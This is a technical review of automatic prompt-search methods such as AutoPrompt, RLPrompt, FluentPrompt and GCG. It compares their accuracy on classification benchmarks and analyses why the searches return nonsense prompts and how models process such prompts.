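A search that starts from readable text can still produce an unreadable prompt. One task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and for GPT-2 XL, GrIPS cut the instruction down to "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." Accuracy rose, although the prompt no longer mentions any classes. This gain should not count for much, because GrIPS raised GPT-2 XL's average over eight tasks to only 58.9 percent, and always giving the most common label would have scored 59.8.

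Prasad and colleagues also compared instructions that described the task with generic ones that only listed the possible labels. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL did better with the generic instructions, at 51.9 percent against 48.4. InstructGPT curie, which is instruction-tuned, did better with the task descriptions, at 57.3 percent against 53.8.

### Accuracy on RoBERTa-large

Deng and colleagues compared these methods on RoBERTa-large, using 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 per class for choosing between prompts. The main results cover six review datasets and AG's News, which contains news stories on four topics. The table shows accuracy in percent.

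| Method | SST-2 (2 classes) | AG's News (4 classes) | Yelp (5 classes) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 82.8 | 76.9 | 42.1 | 68.6 |
| Written instructions | 89.0 | 54.8 | 43.0 | 66.7 |
| One labelled example per class in the input | 85.9 | 74.9 | 49.4 | 72.2 |
| GrIPS | 87.1 | 65.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | 65.7 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| RLPrompt, two tokens | 90.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
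| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 75.8 |
| Soft prompt, five vectors | 73.8 | 82.6 | 49.1 | 69.2 |
| Training all the weights | 80.6 | 84.9 | 51.0 | 69.5 |

The paper gives the average for written instructions as 58.5, but the seven scores in that row average 66.7. The 58.5 is probably an error, since an appendix with four more datasets, where instructions average 28.5, doesn't account for the difference. The reported average makes the instructions look ten points worse than the manual prompts, when they were only two points worse.

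Readable prompts work on RoBERTa, though unevenly. The manual prompts were just "It was" for reviews and "News:" for news stories. The instructions, placed before the input, described the task and defined the labels at length. They scored six points higher than the manual prompt on SST-2 but 22 points lower on AG's News. Choosing the better of the two on each dataset would give an average of 70.6, which is somewhat inflated because the choice uses the test results. RLPrompt's 75.8 is still five points higher.

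The gap is much larger on some of the datasets in the appendix. In one, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as subjective or objective. The manual prompt scored 51.5 percent and the instructions 50.4, both close to chance, while RLPrompt with five tokens scored 81.2. Across the four extra datasets, manual prompts averaged 40.2, AutoPrompt 54.1 and RLPrompt 68.0. Training all the weights gave the highest average, 84.1.

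These comparisons favour RLPrompt because it could test up to 192,000 prompts against labelled examples, whereas each manual prompt was a single wording that Deng and colleagues took from earlier work. A person who wrote and tested many readable prompts would probably close some of the gap. Deng and colleagues also tried prompts made from words that kept recurring in the search's results. The single word "Absolutely" scored 91.7 percent on SST-2, less than a point below the full method. For news, "Reviewer Stories" scored 81.0 percent, slightly more than the search's average. These are ordinary English words, but they don't describe either task.

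The choice of label words can affect accuracy more than whether the prompt is written by hand or found by search. On AG's News, Deng and colleagues replaced the usual label words with the near-synonyms "Global", "Athletics", "Finance" and "Technology". Accuracy fell from 76.9 to 63.5 percent with the manual prompt, and from 77.6 to 65.3 percent with RLPrompt, which searched for new two-token prompts to suit the new words. But on SST-2, RLPrompt stayed between 91 and 93 percent with three different pairs of label words, while the manual prompt ranged from 76.8 to 82.8 percent.

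### When search does worse

AutoPrompt scored 91.4 percent on SST-2 in the original paper by Shin and colleagues, but only 75.0 percent in the comparison by Deng and colleagues. The amount of data probably explains most of the gap, since Shin and colleagues used the full training set and Deng and colleagues used 16 examples per class. In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) varied the number of examples directly, but they also trained RoBERTa-large's weights, so their results reflect the training as well as the prompts. The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

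| Labelled examples per class | AutoPrompt | Manual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.7 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 83.5 | 89.4 |
| 1,000 | 92.5 | 92.3 |

Manual prompts did best in 13 of the 24 combinations of six datasets and four amounts of data. The alternatives were AutoPrompt, training without a prompt, and a method that tunes vectors instead of tokens. Zhou and colleagues had chosen each manual prompt from only four to six options. They suggest AutoPrompt's label words are part of the problem, because words that fit a handful of examples may not suit the rest of the dataset.

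RLPrompt also fails on some tasks. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) tested it with RoBERTa-large in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*. On SNLI, an entailment dataset with three possible answers, it scored 33.5 percent, the same as guessing. Putting one labelled example per class in the input did no better, at 33.3 percent. They then deleted tokens from those examples one by one, keeping a deletion if accuracy on held-out data rose or fell only slightly. This raised the score to 42.0 percent on SNLI, and from 57.2 to 79.7 percent on AG's News, almost level with RLPrompt. So a search that can only delete tokens from readable text sometimes does as well as one that can use the whole vocabulary.

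### Shuffling and deleting tokens

A prompt found by search may work only in the exact form the search produced. Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested this for AutoPrompt on RoBERTa-large with two entailment datasets, CB and MNLI. For each dataset, they ran the search on four different sets of 200 training examples to get four ten-token prompts, then altered the prompts. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa's weights with a manual template and altered the template too. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

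| Change | AutoPrompt, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Manual template with trained weights, CB | Manual template with trained weights, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 37.7 | 95.1 | 65.5 |
| Tokens in random order | 54.2 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 59.3 |
| One token deleted (worst position) | 59.4 | 36.6 | 93.3 | 55.4 |

On CB, shuffling the AutoPrompt tokens lowered the score by 14 points, so their order matters even though it looks random to a reader. Deleting one token lowered the score by 3 to 9 points, depending on the token's position, and deleting the last seven of the ten lowered it to 51.3 percent. The paper's abstract calls the prompts highly sensitive to deletion, while its conclusion calls them relatively robust. The CB results are somewhere between these descriptions. The MNLI scores fell little, but they started close to the 33 percent or so that guessing among three answers would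 give.

The manual template lost less on CB, but this is weak evidence that readable prompts are more robust. Its three prompt tokens are a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, so shuffling them hardly changes what a reader would understand. The weights had also been trained on the task, so they could contain much of what the model needed. A fairer test would shuffle and delete the words of a readable prompt while keeping RoBERTa's weights fixed.

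Prompts also carried over poorly from one dataset to the other, although both involve the same kind of judgement. On CB, the prompts AutoPrompt found using MNLI scored 42.9 percent, while those it found using CB scored 68.3 percent. The gap was larger for the trained models. A model trained on MNLI scored 43.8 percent on CB, while one trained on CB scored 95.1 percent. Fitting one dataset closely but doing badly on a similar one is therefore not unique to nonsense prompts.

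## Why the search returns nonsense

RoBERTa does fairly well with some readable prompts, yet AutoPrompt and RLPrompt seldom return one. The main explanation has three premises:

1. The score depends only on the model's answers, so a prompt earns nothing for being readable.
2. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense.
3. Readable strings don't do so much better on the target model that they win despite being rare.

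If all three are true, a search that selects prompts by score will almost always end on a nonsense prompt, even if nonsense has no special effect on the model.

The premise about the score holds for both methods by design. RLPrompt generates its candidates with distilGPT-2, which on its own would favour ordinary English. But RLPrompt trains its added layer only on the reward, so the search can drift away from English without penalty.

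### Counting the strings

Perplexity gives a rough count of how many of RoBERTa's 50,265<sup>5</sup> five-token strings are fluent. If fluent text has a perplexity of 50, there are about 50 options at each position, so about 50<sup>5</sup>, or 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup>, of the strings are fluent.

| Length in tokens | All strings | Fluent strings | Share that is fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2,500 | 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> |
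| 5 | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |

Each extra token makes fluent strings about a thousand times rarer. The figure of 50 fluent options per position is a guess, but even with 1,000, only one in 320 million five-token strings would be fluent. People can understand some strings with high perplexity, such as "sentiment? pos/neg", but these are also a tiny minority.

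If RLPrompt drew its 192,000 prompts at random, the chance that at least one would be fluent would be about one in five billion. Real searches don't draw at random, so this figure doesn't predict their results, but it gives a rough idea of how strongly a search would have to favour readable text to find any.

### How much better readable strings do

Better scores could pull the search toward readable prompts, but the advantage would have to be enormous. Suppose every fluent string of five tokens worked well and only one nonsense string in a million did. There would be about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> good fluent strings and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> good nonsense ones. A search that drew at random and stopped at the first good string would end on nonsense a billion times as often as on fluent text. It would reliably return readable prompts only if they reached scores that practically no nonsense string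 can reach.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, measured how well random strings work in prompts for decoders. They put a short string between each text and its label, where a person might write "Answer:", and included one labelled example in the input. They drew 160 strings by picking tokens at random from the vocabulary, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and evaluated the best on test data. They drew another 160 by letting a language model write freely with no information about the task, which gave fluent but irrelevant phrases like "In December, I". The table shows average accuracy over nine classification datasets, in percent.

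| Model | "Answer:" | One random string, unselected | Best of 160 random strings | Best of 160 freely written strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

The last two columns never differ by more than a point, so fluency by itself gave almost no advantage. On AG's News, strings of random tokens even beat "Answer:" more often than freely written text did. The rates were 71 and 43 percent with GPT-2 XL, and 21 and 15 percent with Llama 2 7B Chat.

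This supports the third premise for fluent strings in general, but it is weak evidence about prompts that describe the task, because the freely written strings were unrelated to the task. Lu and colleagues also sampled strings from a language model that had been given three labelled examples, and these did only 0.9 percent better than random tokens, in relative terms. But these strings too were mostly fragments in the style of the data, such as "The Wall Street", not instructions. The input also included a labelled example that showed the model what to do, so a description of the task would add less.

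### Why nonsense can beat a human prompt

The counting argument shows that nonsense strings are common, which explains why a search would return one, but not why that string would score higher than a prompt that a person wrote.

On all seven models in the main comparison by Lu and colleagues, an unselected random string did worse than the prompt "Answer:", but the best of 160 did better. This suggests that nonsense prompts outperform the human-written one partly because the search tries many strings and keeps the best, while only one human-written prompt is tested. "Answer:" is also a weak baseline. It doesn't describe the task, and on AG's News with GPT-2 XL it scored 46.5 percent, less than an average random string.

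The winning strings kept their lead on the test data, so they had not just been lucky on the 64 examples used to select them. They also kept much of that lead when the labelled example in the input changed. On AG's News, Lu and colleagues found the best random string for each of five examples, then tried each string with all five. The strings averaged between 72 and 73 percent, compared with 50.6 for "Answer:" and 57.9 for random strings in general. They transferred much less well to other tasks. "GAME paced", the best string for one set of film reviews, scored 75.0 percent on another, where "Answer:" scored 81.2.

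### The missing prior

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BAYESPROMPT*, give the argument a Bayesian form. Their problem is to recover a question from its answer. A search that goes by score looks for the question *q* that gives the answer *a* the highest probability, P(*a* | *q*). But the probability that *q* was the question, given the answer, also depends on how likely anyone was to ask it:

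> P(*q* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*)

P(*q*) is the prior over questions, which a language model can estimate. Leaving out P(*q*) means treating every string of tokens as an equally likely question, and nearly all of those strings are nonsense.

Suppose a nonsense string of ten tokens gives the answer a probability of 0.9, and a fluent question of the same length gives it 0.3. By likelihood alone, the nonsense scores three times higher. But if the fluent question has a perplexity of 50, its prior is about 10<sup>−17</sup>, and if the nonsense has a perplexity of 10,000, its prior is 10<sup>−40</sup>. When each likelihood is multiplied by its prior, the fluent question scores about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times higher.

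Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short answers. The target model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small decoder that they had trained further on such pairs. They compared four ways of finding a question:

- GCG starts from random tokens, uses gradients to propose swaps and keeps the best one, much as AutoPrompt does. It goes by P(*a* | *q*) alone.
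- GCG-Reg is the same search with the prior added to the score.
- GD-PEZ adjusts vectors by gradient and keeps replacing them with the nearest real tokens.
- Their own method samples questions in proportion to P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*).

The sampler needs a reasonable first question. To get one, they trained a second copy of the model on reversed text, so that it can start from an answer and write a question backwards. The sampler then proposes small random edits, of which 60 percent replace tokens, 20 percent insert one and 20 percent delete one. It accepts an edit from *q* to *q*′ with probability

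> min(1, [π(*q*′) × Q(*q* | *q*′)] / [π(*q*) × Q(*q*′ | *q*)])

where π(*q*) is P(*a* | *q*) × P(*q*), and Q(*q*′ | *q*) is the probability of proposing *q*′ from *q*. The Q terms prevent edits that are merely easy to propose from dominating. An edit that makes the question worse can still get through, which helps the sampler leave dead ends. In practice, it accepted only about 2 percent of edits.

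GCG's prompts were gibberish, but they made the answers more probable than the original human questions did. Of the four methods, the sampler produced the most fluent questions, but they made the answers slightly less probable than the human questions did. A language model judged the sampler's question the most plausible for its answer in 329 cases, compared with 23 for GD-PEZ, 13 for GCG and 6 for GCG-Reg. This comparison favored the sampler, because the other three methods started from random tokens and the judge's instructions mentioned naturalness as well as relevance.

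The sampler also recovered the topic of a question more often than the question itself. The original question for "Roger Federer" was who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, but the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". For the two sides in the First World War, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France".

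The results for GCG-Reg complicate the Bayesian explanation. Its score included the prior, but from a random start it still returned strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". When it started from a question written by the reversed model, its prompts were far more fluent, but the answers were less probable given these prompts than given the human questions. So changing the score isn't enough if the search can't reach readable strings. It probably can't reach them because GCG changes one token at a time. Turning gibberish into a sentence takes several changes, and most of them don't make the text more fluent until the others are in place.

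Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, had similar trouble with GCG on a different problem, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. GCG's success depended heavily on the starting text. Their own method first builds several prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and only then swaps tokens.

The Bayesian account fits question recovery better than classification. In question recovery, somebody actually asked a question, so a gibberish reconstruction of it is wrong. A prompt for sorting reviews has no original to recover. Someone who wants only accuracy has no reason to include a prior, and for them a nonsense prompt that scores well is a correct solution.

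### Correcting a bias between label words

Part of what a good prompt does for a classifier is so simple that many different strings can do it. Language models tend to favour some label words whatever the input, often because those words are common in the training text. Suppose a model with no prompt divides its probability between "great" and "terrible" 0.7 to 0.3 when the review gives no evidence either way. On the log-odds scale, this bias is

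> ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

In this example, a mildly positive review adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "great" and a mildly negative one subtracts 0.5. The model answers "great" when the total is above zero. The last column assumes a prompt that lowers the log-odds by 0.85 on every review.

| Review | Total without a prompt | Total with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly positive | +1.35, "great" | +0.50, "great" |
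| Mildly negative | +0.35, "great" | −0.50, "terrible" |

The model could already tell the reviews apart, and the prompt only moved the dividing line to the right place. "Disappointing" might produce that shift, as might any other suitable negative word, alone or surrounded by junk. With four classes, a prompt has to get three such shifts right, so fewer strings work.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this effect in GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. Its method, FluentPrompt, represents the prompt as embeddings. At each step, it moves them along the gradient, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and replaces each one with the nearest real token's embedding. Because of the noise, repeated runs produce varied prompts, so researchers can look for what the good ones have in common.

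The paper measured the bias by giving the model each prompt with a neutral text, such as "This is a movie review", and computing the entropy of the label words. With two label words, an even split has the maximum entropy, 0.69, and a 0.7 to 0.3 split has an entropy of 0.61. Prompts with higher entropy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon product reviews and 0.43 on AG's News. Several good prompts for sentiment contained negative words, as one would expect if the model leans towards "positive".

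Good prompts also matched the topic of the task. Shi and colleagues took the ten best prompts for each dataset and ten random sentences, had GPT-3 continue each one, and counted words related to the task. For SST-2, the good prompts and their continuations averaged 23.4 such words, compared with 1.3 for the random sentences. The match was loose, however, as good prompts for product reviews included "mascara" and "cigars:", and one for news topics was "netflix/genre/netflix".

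Correlations alone can't show that balance and topic make a prompt good. For a stronger test, Shi and colleagues ran the search without labels, rewarding only balanced predictions and a good fit between the prompt and the unlabelled texts. They compared this with an existing correction that adjusts for the bias numerically, without a search. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | SST-2 | Amazon | AG's News |
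|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 66.5 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| Numerical correction for bias | 85.6 | 76.2 | 64.1 |
| Search for balance and topic, without labels | 88.2 | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| FluentPrompt, with labels | 88.9 | 86.4 | 76.4 |

On SST-2, the numerical correction for bias alone provides 19 of the 22 points that FluentPrompt gains over no prompt. It provides a little over half of the gain on AG's News and almost none on Amazon. But the search without labels comes within about a point of FluentPrompt on both review datasets, SST-2 and Amazon. Balance and topic, neither of which requires the prompt to describe the task, therefore together account for nearly everything a prompt achieves on those two datasets.

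These experiments used a decoder, though the piecewise reward in RLPrompt and the entropy bonus in GrIPS also discourage one-sided predictions. Finding out what else nonsense does inside a model, including the role of filler and rare tokens, requires other kinds of experiments.

### What fluency costs

If readable prompts have no great advantage over nonsense, they might do equally well or worse. Two experiments tested this by making a search prefer fluent prompts, with opposite results.

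Deng and colleagues tested RLPrompt on style transfer, where GPT-2 XL rewrote negative restaurant reviews as positive and positive ones as negative while keeping the rest of the content. They ran RLPrompt as usual, then again allowing only the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability at each step. The second column shows the average for three of the fluent prompts produced under this limit.

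| Measure | Unconstrained prompts | Fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompt | 254,000 | 82 |
| Content kept | 72.1 | 52.4 |
| Style changed | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Fluency of the rewritten review | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| Joint score | 61.4 | 46.7 |

With fluent prompts, the model wrote reviews that were more fluent and had the right sentiment more often, but kept much less of what the original said. The joint score, which combines the other three ratings sentence by sentence, fell by almost 15 points, entirely because of this lost content.

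Shi and colleagues instead added a fluency term to FluentPrompt's objective, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

> −(1 − λ) log P(correct label word) − λ log P(prompt)

The term has no effect when λ is 0. The table compares this setting, for ten-token prompts, with λ at 0.003, the best value tested. The perplexities are converted from average logarithms.

| Dataset | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.003 | Perplexity, λ = 0 | Perplexity, λ = 0.003 |
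|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Amazon | 75.3 | 86.4 | 1.7 million | 34,000 |
| AG's News | 74.6 | 76.4 | 3.4 million | 25,000 |

Here, preferring fluent prompts raised accuracy on all three datasets. On Amazon, this preference seems to have fixed a failing search, because the prompts found without it did no better than no prompt.

The experiments probably differ most in how strongly they constrain the prompt. A limit of 20 tokens per step leaves 3.2 million possible five-token prompts, out of more than 10<sup>23</sup>. FluentPrompt kept the whole vocabulary available and gave fluency a weight of 0.3 percent. Its average prompt on SST-2 still had a perplexity of 19,000, which is closer to that of random tokens than to that of English. The result shows that a slight preference for fluency can help, but not that fluent prompts generally work as well as nonsense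 ones.

The task may matter too. A classifier needs only the right relative probabilities for a few words, and a fragment on the right topic can produce them. Rewriting a review requires keeping its details, but a fluent prompt may lead GPT-2 to continue the prompt's subject instead. FluentPrompt also uses gradients to guide each step of its search, while RLPrompt learns only from the scores of finished prompts, so a tight fluency limit may leave RLPrompt with few good prompts to learn from.

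Some evidence suggests that the explanation is the strength of the constraint rather than the task. Choi and colleagues ran the same style-transfer task on OPT, a family of decoders, with a much looser filter that kept about the 10,000 most likely tokens at each step. Their joint score on the largest model was 56.0, compared with 54.1 for RLPrompt, and the gap was wider on the two smaller models. They also changed another part of the search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but a search can clearly favour likely tokens to some extent and still do well on this task.

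In the test by Deng and colleagues, one readable prompt written by a person got a joint score of 62.3, level with the nonsense prompts. So good readable prompts existed, but the constrained search missed them.

A better test would vary the fluency constraint gradually. In the work on internal features, Cardoso and colleagues compared their method with EPO, which optimises several prompts side by side, each with a different penalty for being unnatural. This produces a range of prompts, from fluent ones with a weak effect to strange ones with a strong effect. The same procedure on a classification task would show how much accuracy drops as prompts become more fluent.

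### Fluent text that describes no task

One of FluentPrompt's best five-token prompts for SST-2 was 'Kubrick, "The Shining'. It has a perplexity of 13.1, lower than most ordinary prose, and it scored 87.5 percent. A gibberish prompt from the same search, run without noise or a fluency term, scored 87.6. The Kubrick prompt is fluent, but it doesn't request a judgement, mention sentiment or name the possible answers, so someone who read it without seeing the reviews couldn't work out the task.

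Shi and colleagues report that none of their prompts stated the task. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 large has had no instruction tuning. Another reason is that instructions are rare. Even if 10,000 five-token strings stated the task, they would make up only about one in 30,000 of the fluent strings. A search that rewards fluency and accuracy is therefore unlikely to find an instruction unless it scores much better than other fluent strings, just as a search for accuracy alone is unlikely to find a fluent string.

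### A filter on RoBERTa

Both fluency tests used versions of GPT-2, so neither shows what fluency would cost on an encoder. The closest evidence comes from PIN, the method of Choi and colleagues, which they also tested on RoBERTa-large. PIN addresses RLPrompt's tendency to try unlikely tokens too often. It first drops about 80 percent of the vocabulary at each step, keeping the 10,000 tokens that a small decoder finds most likely. It also replaces RLPrompt's exponential rule for choosing tokens with

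> P(token) = max(*Q* / α − τ, 0)

where *Q* is the estimated value, α again controls how much the search experiments, and the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential rule gives every token some chance, while this one gives most of them none.

PIN averaged 82.8 percent accuracy over seven datasets, and RLPrompt averaged 81.6 percent in the same experiments. The table shows some of the prompts, with each method's average accuracy on the dataset.

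| Dataset | RLPrompt | PIN |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "o overall downright just downright" (91.5) | "This language delivery feels consistently" (92.0) |
| AG's News | "Mum about V" (77.5) | "news Ed Sherman Staff Interview" (82.6) |
| Subjective or objective | "quickly ultimately already four immediately" (82.2) | "Daniel is however already is" (85.1) |

RoBERTa's average accuracy therefore did not fall when the search excluded the strangest tokens. At least some of the strangeness in RLPrompt's prompts was a by-product of the search and did not improve accuracy. But the filter is weak, because allowing 10,000 tokens at each of five positions still leaves 10<sup>20</sup> possible prompts, and only about one in 300 billion is fluent by the earlier count. The SST-2 prompt reads like the start of a sentence about a film's dialogue, but "Daniel is however already is" is still nonsense, and it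 scored three points higher in accuracy than RLPrompt's prompt.

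## What nonsense prompts do inside models, and why chat models respond to them too

Researchers who study how nonsense prompts work inside a model have mostly used decoders. They have tested OPT, Pythia, Llama and several other families, but not the encoder RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same kind of layers and learned from similar text, so much of what they found may apply to it too, but this is an inference. The inference is weakest for findings about the last token of a prompt, because a decoder predicts from the last position, while an encoder predicts at the blank, which can come before or after the prompt.

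### Which units a prompt activates

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, asked whether OPT-1.3b, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters, processes nonsense prompts the same way as human ones. The model had to retrieve facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. One human prompt put "belongs to the continent of" after the name of the place. AutoPrompt found a replacement that worked better, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The researchers also tested soft prompts of five vectors. The table shows averages over 24 kinds of fact.

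| | Human prompts | Nonsense prompts | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 28.8 | 46.1 | 58.0 |
| Perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The nonsense prompts were about 75 times as unexpected to OPT as the human ones, yet its accuracy was 17 percentage points higher with them. It also spread its probability over fewer tokens, so the entropy was lower.

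To see what happens inside the model, Kervadec and colleagues looked at its units. In each layer, information first moves between positions, and then several thousand units process the vector at each position separately. A unit with weights *k* and a constant *b* computes

> *u* = *f*(*x* · *k* + *b*)

where *x* is the vector at that position and *f* is a fixed function. The unit is active if *u* is above zero. Kervadec and colleagues measured how far the sets of active units overlapped for two prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. In OPT-1.3b and the smaller OPT-350m, prompts of the same type had average overlaps of 33 to 66, while prompts of different types had overlaps of only 13 to 26. A simple classifier could also tell the types apart from the active units at any layer.

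In OPT-1.3b, two human prompts that activated similar units tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.61 for two nonsense prompts but only 0.13 for a human prompt and a nonsense one. The model can therefore reach the same answer through largely different units. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the model has a distinct pathway for unnatural language, which arose by accident during training.

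They also looked for units that were typical of one type of prompt and strongly affected the output, then listed the tokens that activated these units most. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "noticed", "really" and "why". Those typical of nonsense prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator", "filename" and "json". This is weak evidence, because only four units in each model counted as typical of nonsense prompts. In OPT-1.3b, those four responded to many more ordinary words.

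As a control, Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, and the resulting prompts had zero accuracy in nearly all cases. A search can't make an arbitrary network retrieve facts just by finding the right string. The prompts depend on something the model learned from its training text, even though that text contained nothing like "sequelsStationrough".

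The overlap figures are harder to interpret because the prompts differed in more than readability. The nonsense prompts led to different answers from the human ones, and the model's internal state should differ when it is about to give a different answer. Prompts of the same type were also more similar as inputs, which alone would raise their overlap. A cleaner comparison would use a readable prompt and a nonsense prompt that produce the same output.

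### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, developed a way to find such pairs. They start from a readable prompt and search for a nonsense prompt that gives nearly the same distribution of outputs, which they call its evil twin. To measure how close two prompts are, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *p*\* is the original prompt, *p* is the candidate and *d* is a reply, the divergence is

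> KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = average of [log P(*d* | *p*\*) − log P(*d* | *p*)]

where the average is over replies that the model writes in response to *p*\*. The divergence is zero if the two prompts give every reply the same probability, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies. The original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the candidate gives each a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

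> 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19

Real replies are far too numerous to list, so Melamed and colleagues draw 100 of them from the model with the original prompt. The term log P(*d* | *p*\*) is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it and simply

> maximise log P(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *p*) + … + log P(*d*<sub>100</sub> | *p*)

This is a maximum-likelihood problem because the goal is to find the prompt that makes the observed replies most likely. The search uses GCG, a gradient-guided method, and starts from either arbitrary tokens or a readable prompt that GPT-4 guesses from the 100 replies.

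Most of their experiments used Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows one of its twins.

| Prompt | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| Original: "Describe the star formation process." | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess: "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | 16.3 |
| Evil twin: "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" | 4.4 |

The divergence is measured over the whole reply, so it grows with the reply's length. If the replies were 100 tokens long, a divergence of 4.4 would mean that each token was about 4 percent less probable with the twin than with the original. With GPT-4's guess, each token would be about 15 percent less probable.

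This does not mean that Vicuna understands the nonsense better than the question. GPT-4's question would probably get a good answer about star formation, but one that begins differently or covers the points in another order, and the KL divergence counts those differences as well as differences in content. GPT-4 also wrote its question without access to Vicuna's probabilities, while the search could optimise the score used to compare the two prompts.

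When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it came closer to the original than that guess did for 92 of 100 instructions. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it did so for only 54. Penalising unlikely text made the twins more fluent but less accurate, and ordinary twins did better 70 percent of the time. Limiting the search to tokens that occur in English text made no significant difference, so at least some of the strangest tokens were unnecessary, as was also the case with the filter that Choi and colleagues applied on RoBERTa.

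The twins also contain some readable phrases. The one for star formation includes "of stars", and the one for a request about a car-sharing platform includes "data model for a driver on a car".

### The last token, keywords and fillers

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined what each token in such prompts does. They gave Pythia-6.9B, a decoder without instruction tuning, passages from Wikipedia and recorded how it continued them. For each continuation, they used GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that made the model write exactly the same words. They found 208 nonsense prompts, each paired with a natural passage that has the same continuation.

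They first deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 percent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would have been enough, so some of the nonsense was padding. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 46.6 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24.1 percent of the tokens that remained.

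The last token could almost never be removed, and almost any replacement for it ruined the continuation. It also tended to fit the text that followed. Neighbouring tokens within the nonsense prompts mostly formed pairs that never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation formed pairs about as common as those in ordinary text. For example, "throne wereiveredceryassociated pursuing Somerset where" led to "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London". The word "where" leads into "he was arrested", while "throne" and "Somerset" suit a story about English nobility.

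Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried the 10,000 most common tokens in each position of the shortened prompts. About three quarters of the prompt tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, and the median number of substitutes was 15. Tokens with few substitutes acted as keywords, and the substitutes usually had related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Tokens with many unrelated substitutes acted as fillers. Unlike padding, a filler can't be deleted, because some token has to occupy its position. In "tables Its 590 chapel wide Rosadian", which led to "marble floor is the largest in the world", replacing "tables" with "app" didn't change the continuation.

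Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The model seems to use the meaning of at least some words in a nonsense prompt, but the general tendency was weak. When one word of the continuation changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for an unrelated token.

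The same experiments on the Wikipedia passages gave similar results. The table shows how similar the continuations are, measured with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1.

| | Nonsense prompts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 10 | 39 |
| Could lose at least one token | 73.2% | more than 99.5% |
| BLEU after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
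| BLEU after shuffling all but the last token | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On average, the model ignored 61 percent of the tokens in a natural passage. The passages were longer than the nonsense prompts, so more tokens could be removed, but almost all of them also had removable tokens among their last ten. Like the nonsense prompts, they had a decisive last token, keywords and fillers. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that nonsense prompts work because of the way language models process text in general.

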